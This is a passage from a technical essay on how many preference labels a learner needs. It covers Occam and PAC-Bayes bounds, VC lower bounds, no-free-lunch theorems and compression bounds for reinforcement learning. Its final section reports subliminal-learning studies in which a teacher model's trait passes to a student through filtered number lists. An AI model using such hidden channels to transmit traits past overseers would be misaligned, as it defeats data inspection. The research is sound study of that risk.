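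A learner can return a short hypothesis even when the target is very long. If a 1,000-bit hypothesis fits 13,955 labels, the guarantee holds even if a full account of the labeller's values would take ten million bits. The target's complexity matters only if it leaves the learner with no short hypothesis that fits. The learner may never return the target itself, because the guarantee allows its hypothesis to disagree with the target on up to 5% of pairs, and those can be any pairs.

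The learner also doesn't have to find the shortest hypothesis that fits, which is often too hard to compute. Kearns and Vazirani (1994) show in the *Occam's Razor* chapter of their learning theory textbook that the hypothesis's length only has to grow more slowly than the number of labels. For example, if a learner's hypotheses take 100√m bits for m labels, about 1.9 million labels guarantee an error of at most 5%. A lookup table that stores every input beside its label fails this condition because its length grows in proportion to the number of labels, so more labels never improve the bound.

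### When no hypothesis fits every label

People make mistakes and disagree with one another, so even the target would contradict some of their labels. For this case the bound compares a hypothesis's error with the rate at which it disagrees with the labels collected. The probability that this observed rate falls short of the true error by t or more is at most e^(−2mt²). Setting that equal to the allowance δ × 2^(−L) and solving for t gives a margin:

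error ≤ observed disagreement + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

With a 1,000-bit code and 13,955 labels, the margin is about 16 percentage points, compared with 5 for a hypothesis that fits every label. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so reducing it to 5 points takes about 140,000 labels, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 3.5 million.

The square-root form is simple, but its bound is looser than necessary when the observed disagreement is low, because it ignores that a count of rare events varies less from sample to sample than a count of common ones. Langford gives a sharper form that accounts for this. For a hypothesis that disagrees with 10% of the 13,955 labels, the square-root form limits the error to about 26% and the sharper form to about 22%.

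### What the guarantee depends on

The bound holds only if the code is chosen before anyone sees the labels. Suppose a developer trained a network until it had memorised 50,000 labels, then designed a language in which that network had a one-bit codeword. The formula would give an error bound of 0.011%, even if the network did no better than chance on new pairs. With different labels the developer would have designed a different language, so the allowances no longer cover all the hypotheses that the learner might have chosen. Once the code is set, the learner may use the labels in any way to choose among the hypotheses.

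A code may use anything other than the labels, including a pretrained model that was not trained on them. L is then a conditional description length, which can be much shorter. If defining a concept takes 5,000 bits in a language that lacks it, every hypothesis that uses the concept needs another 69,000 labels for the same 5% guarantee.

Aaronson discusses a well-known version of this problem. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. In a language with "grue" but without "green", the hypothesis that all emeralds are green takes longer to state than the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue. Aaronson argues that such differences matter less as learning problems grow. But they remain for a single target of fixed size, as does the constant in the invariance theorem.

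The proof works for any small set of hypotheses, even complex ones. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi numbers all possible hypotheses and keeps only those whose number has the form p^(p^p), where p is a prime no larger than the number of labels. For 50,000 labels, there are 5,133 such primes. If one of these hypotheses fits all the labels, its error is below 0.03% with 99% confidence, even though most of the hypotheses are enormous programs. A code made for this list can represent each one in about 13 bits.

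None of Shalizi's 5,133 programs is likely to fit the data. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, take up the same issue in reply to the philosopher Daniel Herrmann, who had argued that a learner restricted to the most complex hypotheses would get the same guarantee as one restricted to the simplest. They answer that a class may have no most complex hypothesis, since one can always write a longer description, but they agree that the guarantee depends on the number of candidates. In their view, the advantage of ordering hypotheses by length is practical. Length cannot go below zero, so a learner with no information about the target can start with the shortest hypotheses and try longer ones until one fits.

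The labels must also be independent draws from one source, and new pairs must come from that same source. Langford calls independence the only assumption in his tutorial that nobody can verify. It is doubtful for preference data if one annotator labels many similar pairs, or if developers choose later pairs based on earlier labels. Aaronson considers the need for an unchanging source the theory's most serious drawback. The theory describes learning like that of a student who prepares for an exam by solving last year's problems. A bound on average error also gives little protection if the goals a developer wants to tell apart differ only on rare inputs.

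Finally, the guarantee applies to any hypothesis that fits the labels, but it doesn't show how to find one. Cryptographers use functions that look random to anyone without a secret key. With a 256-bit key there are 2^256 such functions, so about 3,640 labels are enough to guarantee that any of them that fits the labels has an error of at most 5%. If the cryptography is secure, no learner can find such a function in a reasonable time.

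### Why the bound cannot be reversed

An Occam bound gives a number of labels that is enough for low error, though fewer may also be enough. If a ten-million-bit hypothesis fits 50,000 labels, the formula limits its error to 13,863%. This bound is vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100%, but that is not evidence that the hypothesis predicts badly.

The formula can require many more labels than are needed to identify the target. Each of the 16 parity functions has a 4-bit code, and the formula requires 148 labels to guarantee an error of at most 5%. But 11 labels on randomly drawn inputs identify the target with a probability above 99%. With 11 labels, the formula guarantees only that the error is at most 67%, which is higher than the 50% error expected from guessing.

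A test on fresh labels separates complexity from error even more clearly. Suppose the ten-million-bit hypothesis also agrees with 93 labels that played no part in choosing it. We can treat it as a single hypothesis fixed in advance, for which the bound is ln(1/δ)/m. Its error is then at most 5% with 99% confidence, regardless of its length. The term L ln 2 is needed only when we use the same labels to choose a hypothesis and to check it.

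Labels set aside for a test cannot be used for training, and Langford notes that this loss can be severe when labels are scarce. Even so, a test often gives the better guarantee. In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) compared test-based bounds with PAC-Bayes bounds, which generalise the Occam bound, on artificial problems with as few as 30 data points. They optimised both the learners and the bounds for these problems, and the sharpest test-based bounds still gave stronger guarantees.

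Langford proves that the Occam bound is sometimes tight. In his construction, each hypothesis predicts with its own noisy copy of the label, and the errors in different copies are independent. With probability only slightly below δ, the best-fitting hypothesis has an error at least as large as the bound. So a bound that holds for all problems can't be much tighter unless it uses more information than the code length, the number of labels, δ and the observed fit. But the predictions of different hypotheses usually overlap. If all the hypotheses made the same predictions, the bound for fresh labels would apply, however many hypotheses there were.

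No theorem can reverse the bound, as the crude argument requires, by setting a minimum number of labels that every learner needs to learn a target of complexity K. For any target, however complex, there is a learner that has it built in and returns it whatever the labels are, so this learner needs no labels.

### Lower bounds for whole classes

Lower bounds do exist for learners that must work for many possible targets. They use the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class of hypotheses "shatters" a set of k inputs if, for each of the 2^k ways of labelling them, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters.

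Aaronson's example is the class of intervals on a line, where each hypothesis outputs 1 inside its interval and 0 outside. The VC dimension is 2 because intervals can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points 1, 0, 1, since an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension of a finite class H is at most log₂ |H|. The 16 parity functions reach this limit with a dimension of 4, and the class of all 65,536 functions on the same inputs reaches it with a dimension of 16.

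Li, Tromp and Vitányi (2003), in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, give the lower bound that Ehrenfeucht and others proved for a class of VC dimension d:

m > max( (d − 1)/(32ε), (1/ε) ln(1/δ) )

A learner needs more than this many labels to reach an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every target in the class and every source of inputs. The first term comes from considering a shattered set, a set of inputs that targets in the class can label in every possible combination. Labels for some of these inputs therefore give no information about the labels of the others. If the source rarely produces most of these inputs, the learner has to guess many of their labels, and however it guesses, some target in the class makes the guesses wrong too often.

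The theorem shows that every learner has some hard target within the class, but which target is hard depends on how the learner guesses, so the same target need not be hard for every learner. A class of 2^1,000 hypotheses has a VC dimension of at most 1,000. If the dimension is 1,000, a learner needs more than 624 labels to learn any target in the class with an error of at most 5%, and by the Occam bound 13,955 are enough.

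If a class of goals had a VC dimension of ten million, the same formula would require about 6.25 million labels, far more than the 50,000 in the running example. This would be a sound objection to a developer who wanted one learner that could acquire any goal in the class. The objection has the same form as the limit on how many outcomes a set of labels can select among, because both depend on the number of alternatives the learner must allow for.

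Something like a converse of the Occam theorem also holds for many natural classes. Board and Pitt, in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms*, showed that if such a class is learnable, it also has an efficient algorithm that compresses its data into a short hypothesis. Li and colleagues extended the result to more classes. In one version of their proof, they run the learner on a sample, list the few inputs it gets wrong, and patch the hypothesis to correct them. The examples the learner used, together with the exceptions, then describe the patched hypothesis. The result guarantees that a compressing algorithm exists for the class, but not that any particular learner compresses or that a learnable target has a short description.

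### Counting only what the learner might return

The paper's main result is a sharper Occam bound, which further weakens the link between a target's length and the number of labels. The bound replaces the length of the returned hypothesis with its conditional description length given the target. For a fixed target, fewer than 2^k hypotheses have a conditional description length below k bits. If the learner only returns such hypotheses, the union bound needs to cover only those.

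For example, suppose a labeller accepts an attempt only if it meets every requirement on a list. Each attempt has 100 yes-or-no features, and each requirement is either that a particular feature be present or that it be absent. A standard learner starts by requiring every feature to be both present and absent, which no attempt can satisfy. Whenever the labeller accepts an attempt, the learner drops the requirements that the attempt failed. It never drops a requirement on the labeller's list, because an accepted attempt meets all of them.

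Anyone who knows the real list can therefore describe the learner's hypothesis by stating only what it requires of the other features. If the list covers 90 features, the hypothesis can require each of the remaining 10 to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. That makes 3^10, or 59,049, possible hypotheses, plus the initial one, and 312 labels are enough for an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence. If the list covers only 5 features, there are about 3^95 possible hypotheses, and the same calculation gives 2,180 labels.

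The longer list takes about 134 bits to specify and the shorter one about 31, so the more complex target needs fewer labels here. A greedy learner does better than this one on short lists, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could not use the sharpened bound to certify a model, because it assumes the developer already knows the target.

### No free lunch, and structure in real data

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to support a much more general pessimism. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a version for functions from a finite set of inputs to binary labels. Averaged equally over all such functions, every learner's error is exactly 50% on inputs whose labels it has not seen. Under this equal weighting, the labels seen so far give no information about the rest, which is also why the learner with 65,536 equally weighted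 functions stayed at chance. The crude argument makes a similar assumption when it requires each bit of the target to come from the labels.

Under a second version of the theorem, every learner has some task on which it probably does badly even though another learner does perfectly. This version does not average over tasks. It is consistent with the learner that has the target built in, which does perfectly on one task and fails on most others. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) attributes this version to Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David.

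The usual reply is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible functions. Lattimore and Hutter observe that under the uniform assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. They replace the uniform assumption with a prior that favours labels which short programs can generate, and prove that some learner then has an average error below one half. They call this result "extremely weak". It applies when the learner has already seen the labels of all but a fixed number of inputs, and it does not specify how far below one half the error falls.

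Goldblum and colleagues support the reply with experiments. They trained networks on a range of datasets, compressed the networks, and added each network's compressed size to the number of bits needed to encode the labels using that network. For most of the datasets, the total was well below the size of the uncompressed labels, which would almost never happen if the labels were random. They also reshaped tables of data, such as records of flight delays and clicks on links, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. Although these data had no spatial structure, Occam-style bounds based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of the networks' accuracy. GPT-3 also gave higher probability to simpler number sequences, meaning those with shorter descriptions, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

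The no-free-lunch theorems and the learning guarantees are both correct, and *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2023) explains how they fit together. Under a guarantee, the learner will do well compared with the best hypothesis in the class it considers, while the theorems show that no class is good for every problem.

For preference learning, it remains an empirical question whether some hypothesis with a short code, in a language fixed before the labels arrive, agrees with most of people's choices. The experiments on flight delays and images make it more plausible that a general-purpose network would find such a hypothesis, but they did not test judgements about which of two answers is better. A developer can test this directly by training a reward model, compressing it and counting how often the compressed model disagrees with the labels.

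## PAC-Bayes bounds: distance from the prior in place of code length

The Occam bound on error grows with the number of bits needed to specify the exact hypothesis the learner returns. For a neural network, this specifies more than necessary, because a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the predictions unchanged and a vast number of weight settings fit the labels equally well. A PAC-Bayes bound grows only with the number of bits needed to narrow the prior down to a group of acceptable hypotheses.

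Suppose a prior gives equal weight to 1,024 hypotheses, so naming one takes 10 bits. If 256 of them fit the labels and the learner picks one of those at random, only 2 bits count toward the bound. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, explain the saving in terms of messages. A sender who may name any of the 256 can use the choice to carry a separate 8-bit message, which leaves a net length of 10 − 8 = 2 bits.

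### The bound

The learner now returns a distribution over hypotheses and makes each prediction with a hypothesis drawn from it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such distribution Q satisfies

kl(r̂, r) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m

- m is the number of labels, drawn independently from one source.
- P is the prior, which the learner fixes before the sample arrives.
- Q is the posterior, the distribution that the learner uses afterwards. It may come from Bayes' rule or from any other procedure.
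- r̂ is the rate at which hypotheses drawn from Q disagree with the m labels, on average.
- r is their average error on new inputs from the same source.
- KL(Q‖P) is the sum over hypotheses of Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)). Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.
- kl(r̂, r) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities r̂ and r.

Since kl(r̂, r) is at least 2(r − r̂)², the error exceeds the observed disagreement by at most the square root of half the right-hand side of the bound. If every hypothesis in Q fits all the labels, then r̂ is zero and kl(0, r) equals ln(1/(1 − r)), which is at least r, so r is at most the right-hand side.

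"PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces the field to work by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson and to David McAllester's first bounds. Langford and Matthias Seeger published a version of the bound above in 2001, and Andreas Maurer tightened it in 2004.

### Why it holds

The proof rests on an inequality called the change of measure. Let φ be any function that assigns a number to each hypothesis. Its average under Q is limited by an average under P:

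E_Q[φ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^φ]

The proof starts by moving the KL term to the left, which makes the left side the average under Q of ln( P(h)e^φ(h) / Q(h) ). An average of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). Q cancels inside that average, which leaves E_P[e^φ].

Now let φ(h) be m × kl(r̂(h), r(h)), which is large when r̂(h), measured on the sample, is far from r(h). Maurer showed that for any hypothesis fixed in advance, e^φ averages at most 2√m over random samples. Since P was also fixed in advance, E_P[e^φ] also averages at most 2√m over random samples. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so E_P[e^φ] is at most 2√m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. To get the bound, we substitute this into the first inequality, divide by m, and use Jensen's inequality again to replace the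 average of the divergences with the divergence of the averages.

The Occam proof assigned each hypothesis its own failure probability. The PAC-Bayes proof uses a single event that depends only on the prior and the sample, and when that event occurs, the bound holds for every Q at once. The learner can therefore choose Q after seeing the labels, and can even choose the Q that minimizes the bound.

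### A learner that settles on one hypothesis

If Q puts all its weight on one hypothesis h, then KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)). If h has a codeword of L bits and the prior is P(h) = 2^(−L), this equals L ln 2, the term in the Occam bound. The PAC-Bayes bound differs only by the extra term ln(2√m). In the earlier example of a 1,000-bit code and 13,955 labels, this term adds 5.5 to a numerator of about 698, which raises the limit on error from 5% to 5.04%.

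Langford asked in 2002 whether a better proof could remove this term, and the question is still open. Foong and colleagues prove that the general method behind most PAC-Bayes bounds cannot, on average, give a tighter bound than the one without the term. They leave open whether the method can match that bound.

An ordinary compressed file does not mark its own end, so using one as the code adds a second small term. Lotfi and colleagues use 2 ln L, which is about 14 nats, or 20 bits, for a 1,000-bit file.

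### KL divergence as total surprisal

PAC-Bayes bounds also connect to the accounting for labels without errors. There a Bayesian learner rescales the hypotheses that survive by dividing their weights by the volume of the version space, so Q(h)/P(h) equals 1/volume for each of them. Therefore

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/volume)

The volume is also the probability that the learner assigned to all the labels together, so the distance from prior to posterior equals the labels' total surprisal. This surprisal, which depends on both the labels and the learner, is the complexity term in the bound on error for new inputs. When there are many labels, the bound is roughly the average surprisal per label, in nats.

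For the learner with 16 parity functions, four labels rule out all but one. The KL divergence from its prior is then ln 16, which is 2.77 nats or 4 bits, the same as the total surprisal found earlier. The learner that began with all 65,536 functions has the same KL divergence from its prior after four labels.

Suppose the training data are 1,000 labelled strings of 40 binary digits, drawn at random as the bound requires, and δ is 0.01. A learner that considers only the 2^40 parity functions ends at most 40 bits from its prior, and the bound limits its error to 3.6%. A learner that starts with equal weight on every possible function ends 1,000 bits from its prior, and the bound limits its error to 50.4%. Its true error is 50%, because it can only guess the labels of new strings.

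The equality no longer holds when the labeller can make errors. The KL divergence is then the total surprisal minus the surprisal that the labels would still have for someone who knew the hypothesis, averaged over the posterior. If the labeller of the 16 parity functions mislabels each example with probability 0.1, the four labels still have a surprisal of 4 bits, but the KL divergence is only 2.12 bits, and the other 1.88 bits are noise.

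These equalities hold for Bayesian learners. A developer can't add up a network's losses during gradient descent and put the total into the formula as though it were a KL divergence.

### Fewer bits than labels

Bernstein and Yue draw a simple conclusion from this. Suppose a model fits n binary labels and extracts b bits from them. If b is at least n, the model may have memorised the labels. If b is less than n, it must have captured some structure, and if b is far less than n, it has found a simple rule and should predict well.

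A counting argument makes the rule precise. If the n labels are fair coin flips, at most one label sequence in 2^k can have a surprisal of n − k bits or less under a prior fixed in advance. For 50,000 labels, the chance of fitting coin flips in 49,980 bits or less is below one in a million, so labels that a learner fits this well are almost certainly not coin flips.

The structure may be trivial, though. If annotators prefer the new model's answer 90% of the time, a prior that gives that answer 90% probability can encode 50,000 labels in about 23,450 bits without using any differences between inputs. The PAC-Bayes bound still holds in this case, since an average of 0.47 bits per label limits the error to about 28%, and always choosing the new model's answer has an error of 10%.

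The favourable case in Bernstein and Yue's rule is a solution that takes fewer bits to encode than there are labels. A small number of bits from the labels is therefore a good sign under this rule, rather than a shortage as in the crude argument.

Bernstein and Yue calculated b for networks of unlimited width, whose outputs under random weights follow a known probability distribution. The result depends on how strongly the architecture links the outputs for different inputs. If it doesn't link them at all, fitting n labels takes n bits. If every random network gives the same answer for all of one class and the opposite answer for all of the other, half of the networks are right without training, and fitting any number of labels takes 1 bit. Bernstein and Yue then compared their bounds with the results of networks of ordinary width trained on handwritten digits. For telling odd digits from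 even ones, the bounds were loose but better than chance. For coin-flip labels, which the networks also fitted almost perfectly, the bound was worse than chance, as it should be, because such labels can't be predicted.

Their bound limits the average error over the version space, but training returns only one member of it. If the average is 2%, at most a fifth of the version space, by prior weight, can have an error of 10% or more. Gradient descent could in principle favour that fifth. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, cite evidence that it mostly does not. In earlier comparisons, gradient descent reached a given function with roughly the same probability as drawing random weights until a network fitted the labels. They also widened the range of the initial weights in small networks, which changed the prior so that simple functions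 were less dominant. The altered networks still fitted their training labels, but made significantly more errors on new inputs when the target was simple.

### Averages over training sets

So far the KL divergence has belonged to one learner and one sample. Averaging over all the samples that a source might produce brings in mutual information. Let S be the sample, W the learned weights, Q_S the distribution of W given S, and Q̄ the average of Q_S over samples. Then

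average of KL(Q_S‖P) = I(S; W) + KL(Q̄‖P)

If the prior is Q̄, the best possible choice, the second term is zero and only the mutual information between the sample and the learned weights remains.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved a bound in terms of this quantity. For error rates, the expected difference between error on new inputs and error on the sample is at most

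√( I(S; W) / 2m )

with I in nats. Daniel Russo and James Zou had proved a similar result for finite sets of hypotheses, and Xu and Raginsky extended it to infinite ones, as *An Optimal Transport View on Generalization* (2018) recounts. The limit applies to an average over samples, so it gives no guarantee for the one sample a developer has.

Shannon information is properly used here, but I(S; W) is the mutual information between the sample and the learned weights, not the entropy of the labels. For example, 50,000 coin-flip labels have an entropy of 50,000 bits. A learner that returns the same weights for every sample has a mutual information of zero, and its expected error is the same on new inputs as on the sample. A learner that stores every label has a mutual information of at least 50,000 bits. For that learner, the formula gives an upper limit of 59 percentage points or more on the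 difference between the two errors, and the true difference is 50 points.

I(S; W) also doesn't measure how much the learner had to find out. Suppose the target is always the same parity function, and the sample is always large enough to identify it. The learner ends with the same function every time, so its output doesn't depend on the sample, and I(S; W) is zero. Yet the learner moved 4 bits from its uniform prior. All 4 bits are in the second term of the equation above, because the best prior for this source puts all its probability on the target. A developer would need to know the target to write that prior down.

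Weights can also store details of the sample that never affect a prediction, which inflates I(S; W). Partly for this reason, *On information captured by neural networks* (2023) develops bounds based on the information in a network's predictions instead.

### What may shape the prior

The proof holds for any prior P that doesn't depend on the sample, however good P is. P can therefore include a network pretrained on other data, just as a code for the Occam bound can.

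The prior P must not depend on the sample, because one step in the proof relies on e^φ averaging at most 2√m over samples drawn after P was fixed. For 50,000 labels, that limit is about 447. A prior that puts all its weight on a network that has already memorised those labels is the counterpart of the one-bit codeword designed after the fact. If that network does no better than chance on other data, e^φ is 2^50,000, and the step fails.

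Lotfi and colleagues showed in 2022 how much the choice of prior matters for networks that classify images. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy had obtained the first non-vacuous bound for a neural network in 2017, which limited the error rate to 16.1% on a two-class version of the handwritten digits. To get much smaller descriptions, Lotfi's group chose random directions in the space of weights and trained only the distance to move along each one. They then rounded these distances to a few levels and compressed the result. Their best network for the ten digits fitted in 0.38 kilobytes, about 3,000 bits, compared with 6.23 kilobytes for the network behind the previous best bound.

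| Images | Prior built before any training | Prior from a network trained on other images | Prior from part of the same training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 11.6% | 9.0% | 1.4% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 32.8% | 28.2% | 10.1% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 58.2% | 35.1% | 16.6% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 94.6% | 81.3% | 44.4% |

(Each figure is an upper limit on error with 95% confidence. Guessing gives 90% error with ten classes and 99% with a hundred.)

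Pretraining on other images tightened every bound, including the CIFAR-10 bound by 23 points. Shuffling the CIFAR-10 labels raised the bounds to 100%. A network large enough to fit the shuffled labels took more bits to describe than the labels did.

The last column explains the least, although its results look best. The researchers trained a network on one part of the data, used it as the prior, and calculated the bound on the rest. This is valid because the labels used in the bound did not influence the prior. But the KL divergence was close to zero, so nearly all the learning had happened before the bound applied, and the bound was little more than a test on fresh labels. Lotfi and colleagues make the same point about pretrained networks. A bound of this kind constrains fine-tuning but does not explain the pretrained network, so a short distance from such a prior shows only that the labels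 had little left to add.

### Bounds for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

The same group extended compression bounds to the pretraining of language models in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), which gave the first non-vacuous results. Bounds for reinforcement learning followed in July 2026, when Zhu, Alur and Kang published *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which gives bounds for a model with 4 billion parameters. "Verifiable" means that a program can check each answer.

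The obstacle was that a language model answers at random. It picks each token according to its predicted probabilities, so the same prompt can earn different rewards. Zhu and colleagues use an equivalent procedure in which one draws random noise in advance, adds it to the score of each possible token, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise doesn't depend on how anyone trained the model. Once it is fixed, the prompt and the model determine the answer, and the usual argument works. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update to the model satisfies

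expected reward ≥ measured reward − Δ(1 + 1/√n) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

where m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of answers sampled for each, Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward, and C is the compressed size of the update in bits. The posterior is a single update, so this is essentially the Occam bound for imperfect hypotheses, with the pretrained model built into the language.

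The bound is useful only if C is far smaller than m. For about 500,000 prompts, the update must shrink to a few kilobytes. *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that the smallest standard LoRA add-on for such a model is more than 500 times that size. But the bound depends only on the final update, so the search for it can use any amount of capacity. The researchers used this freedom in three steps.

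First they trained a "teacher", Qwen3.5-4B with a large add-on, by ordinary reinforcement learning. Then they trained a "student", the same model with a tiny add-on of the kind Morris and colleagues used for the 13-parameter update. The student's add-on had 3,984 trainable numbers, 16 in each of 249 parts of the network. The student attempted the tasks and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token of its own attempts. Finally they rounded each number in the student's add-on to one of five levels and compressed the list. The bit count includes the values of the five levels and 4 bits to record which of ten options they chose for the number of levels.

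The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. When the tiny add-on learned directly from rewards instead of from a teacher, the bounds were about 15% worse on average.

| Domain | Prompts | Compressed update | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
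| Database queries (Text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

(The margins follow from the formula with 95% confidence and 64 answers per prompt. They include about 2 points because the researchers measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the prompts.)

Zhu and colleagues report bounds 6–11% below the students' measured accuracy, which agrees with these margins, and 9–51% above the untrained model's accuracy. For database queries, they also give figures on the reward scale used in training, where a malformed answer scores −1, a wrong one 0 and a right one 1. The student scored 0.64 and the untrained model 0.04, and the bound was 0.56. The paper calls these figures accuracies, but they are calculated from the raw reward, so they are better read as average rewards.

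All four updates take up less than a kilobyte, so a message that short is enough to make Qwen3.5-4B much better at writing database queries, if the recipient already has the model and the decoding program. An even smaller update needs fewer prompts to limit the gap between accuracy on the training problems and on new ones. For the 208-bit update of Morris and colleagues, 7,500 problems would limit the gap to about 10 points.

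These bounds are weaker certificates than a plain test. Under the published settings, the final teacher and student each trained for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 of the 456,285 mathematics prompts. The researchers could have tested the student on unused prompts. Their formula for a model chosen without reference to the test data gives a margin of about 2.4 points with 4,096 such prompts, instead of 10.9. The compression bound is more valuable as an explanation, because it connects accuracy on new prompts to the small size of the change.

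The theorem also requires that the prior not depend on these particular prompts, so they must not have shaped Qwen3.5-4B. The datasets are public, and some of them, such as the MMLU exam questions, appeared years before the model. If pretraining included the answers, it could have inflated the measured accuracy without adding any bits to the compressed update. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

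### Inputs after deployment

Like the Occam bound, PAC-Bayes bounds cover only new inputs from the source that produced the sample. If a bound limits the error to 5% and one in ten deployment inputs is of a kind the source never produces, the error in deployment could reach 14.5%, because the bound does not limit the error on that tenth.

Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the other three domains. The student trained on mathematics did well on them, and its guaranteed accuracy on general knowledge was 25.9 points above the untrained model's. For the student trained on database queries, the guaranteed accuracy on mathematics was 4 points below the untrained model's measured accuracy, though part of that gap comes from the bound's margin. Computing these guarantees required checkable tasks from the new domain. When such tasks are available, the formula no longer includes the compressed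 size, and the bound is equivalent to an ordinary test.

In a task with many steps, each step depends on the ones before it, so a developer can't count the steps as independent samples. Zhu and colleagues count a whole episode as one sample. This works if the environment behaves the same way in training and in use, so they exclude live online tools. For agents that learn continuous control, *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* instead gives a bound that depends on how quickly the influence of earlier steps fades.

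In RLHF, a bound on the reward model's error applies to answers drawn from the same distribution as those that people compared. Training then changes the distribution of answers, because the language model learns to produce ones that the reward model rates highly.

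## Experiments in which the learner's starting point decides what is learned

Nobody can write down a language model's prior, but researchers can train different models on the same data and compare the results. Two groups did this in 2025, one with lists of numbers and the other with random rewards. A third group that year kept the training answers the same and changed only the stated reason for the request.

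### A preference passed on through numbers

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything other than numbers and trained a second model, the student, to predict the remaining replies. The student never saw the instruction that gave the teacher its trait. When the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the trait had no such effect. The trait mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student came from different base models.

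The datasets held about 10,000 replies. If we assume each reply contained ten three-digit numbers, the format could carry about 100 bits per reply, or a million bits in all. That is far more than is needed to specify an animal, but it is the same for every student, so we can't use the entropy to predict that one student will acquire the trait and another won't.

On the learner-relative account, the effect depends on which hypotheses the student links to the digits. Suppose that at certain places in the lists, an owl-loving version of the teacher writes a 7 with probability 60% and an ordinary version with probability 50%. For a student whose hypotheses include both versions, each such place gives on average 0.03 bits in favour of the owl-loving version, and a thousand of them give 29 bits. A student whose hypotheses don't link digits to owls learns the digit frequencies but nothing about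 owls.

Later experiments found such places. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work by Schrodi and colleagues on "divergence tokens", the rare positions at which teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. Hiding those tokens from the student mostly removed the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) recounts that shuffling the numbers within each reply also destroys the signal, even though the replies still contain the same numbers.

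### Why a shared start matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem. Let the teacher and student start with the same weights. The teacher takes one small gradient step that lowers some loss, for example one that rewards a love of owls, and its weights move by δ. Its outputs on any set of inputs then change by about Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student now takes one small step of size η towards the teacher's outputs on those inputs. With squared error as the measure of mismatch, it moves by about

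η JᵀJδ

The component of this movement along δ is proportional to |Jδ|², so it can't be negative, and it is positive unless the teacher's outputs on these inputs are identical to the starting model's. Since moving along δ lowered the teacher's loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from other weights, its J is different and so is the gap between its outputs and the teacher's, so its movement has no particular relation to δ.

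The theorem assumes a shared starting point, very small steps, and a student that imitates the teacher's outputs directly. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result that covers only the student's first update. Once the teacher has moved far from the starting point, later updates may match its visible outputs by changing the student in unrelated directions. The language-model experiments fall outside these assumptions because their students took many steps and saw sampled numbers instead of full probabilities, and their teachers often got their trait from an instruction rather than a gradient step. This last difference may matter little, since *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites a finding by Blank and colleagues that adding one vector to the model's activations has nearly the same effect as the instruction, and that the student learns a vector aligned with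 it.

A shared starting point does not guarantee transfer, though. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, asking each student 50 questions, 100 times each. They found no transfer with Llama 3.1. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the result depended on the rank of the LoRA add-on, which sets how many parameters training can change. The untrained model named the wolf in 8.9% of its replies. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

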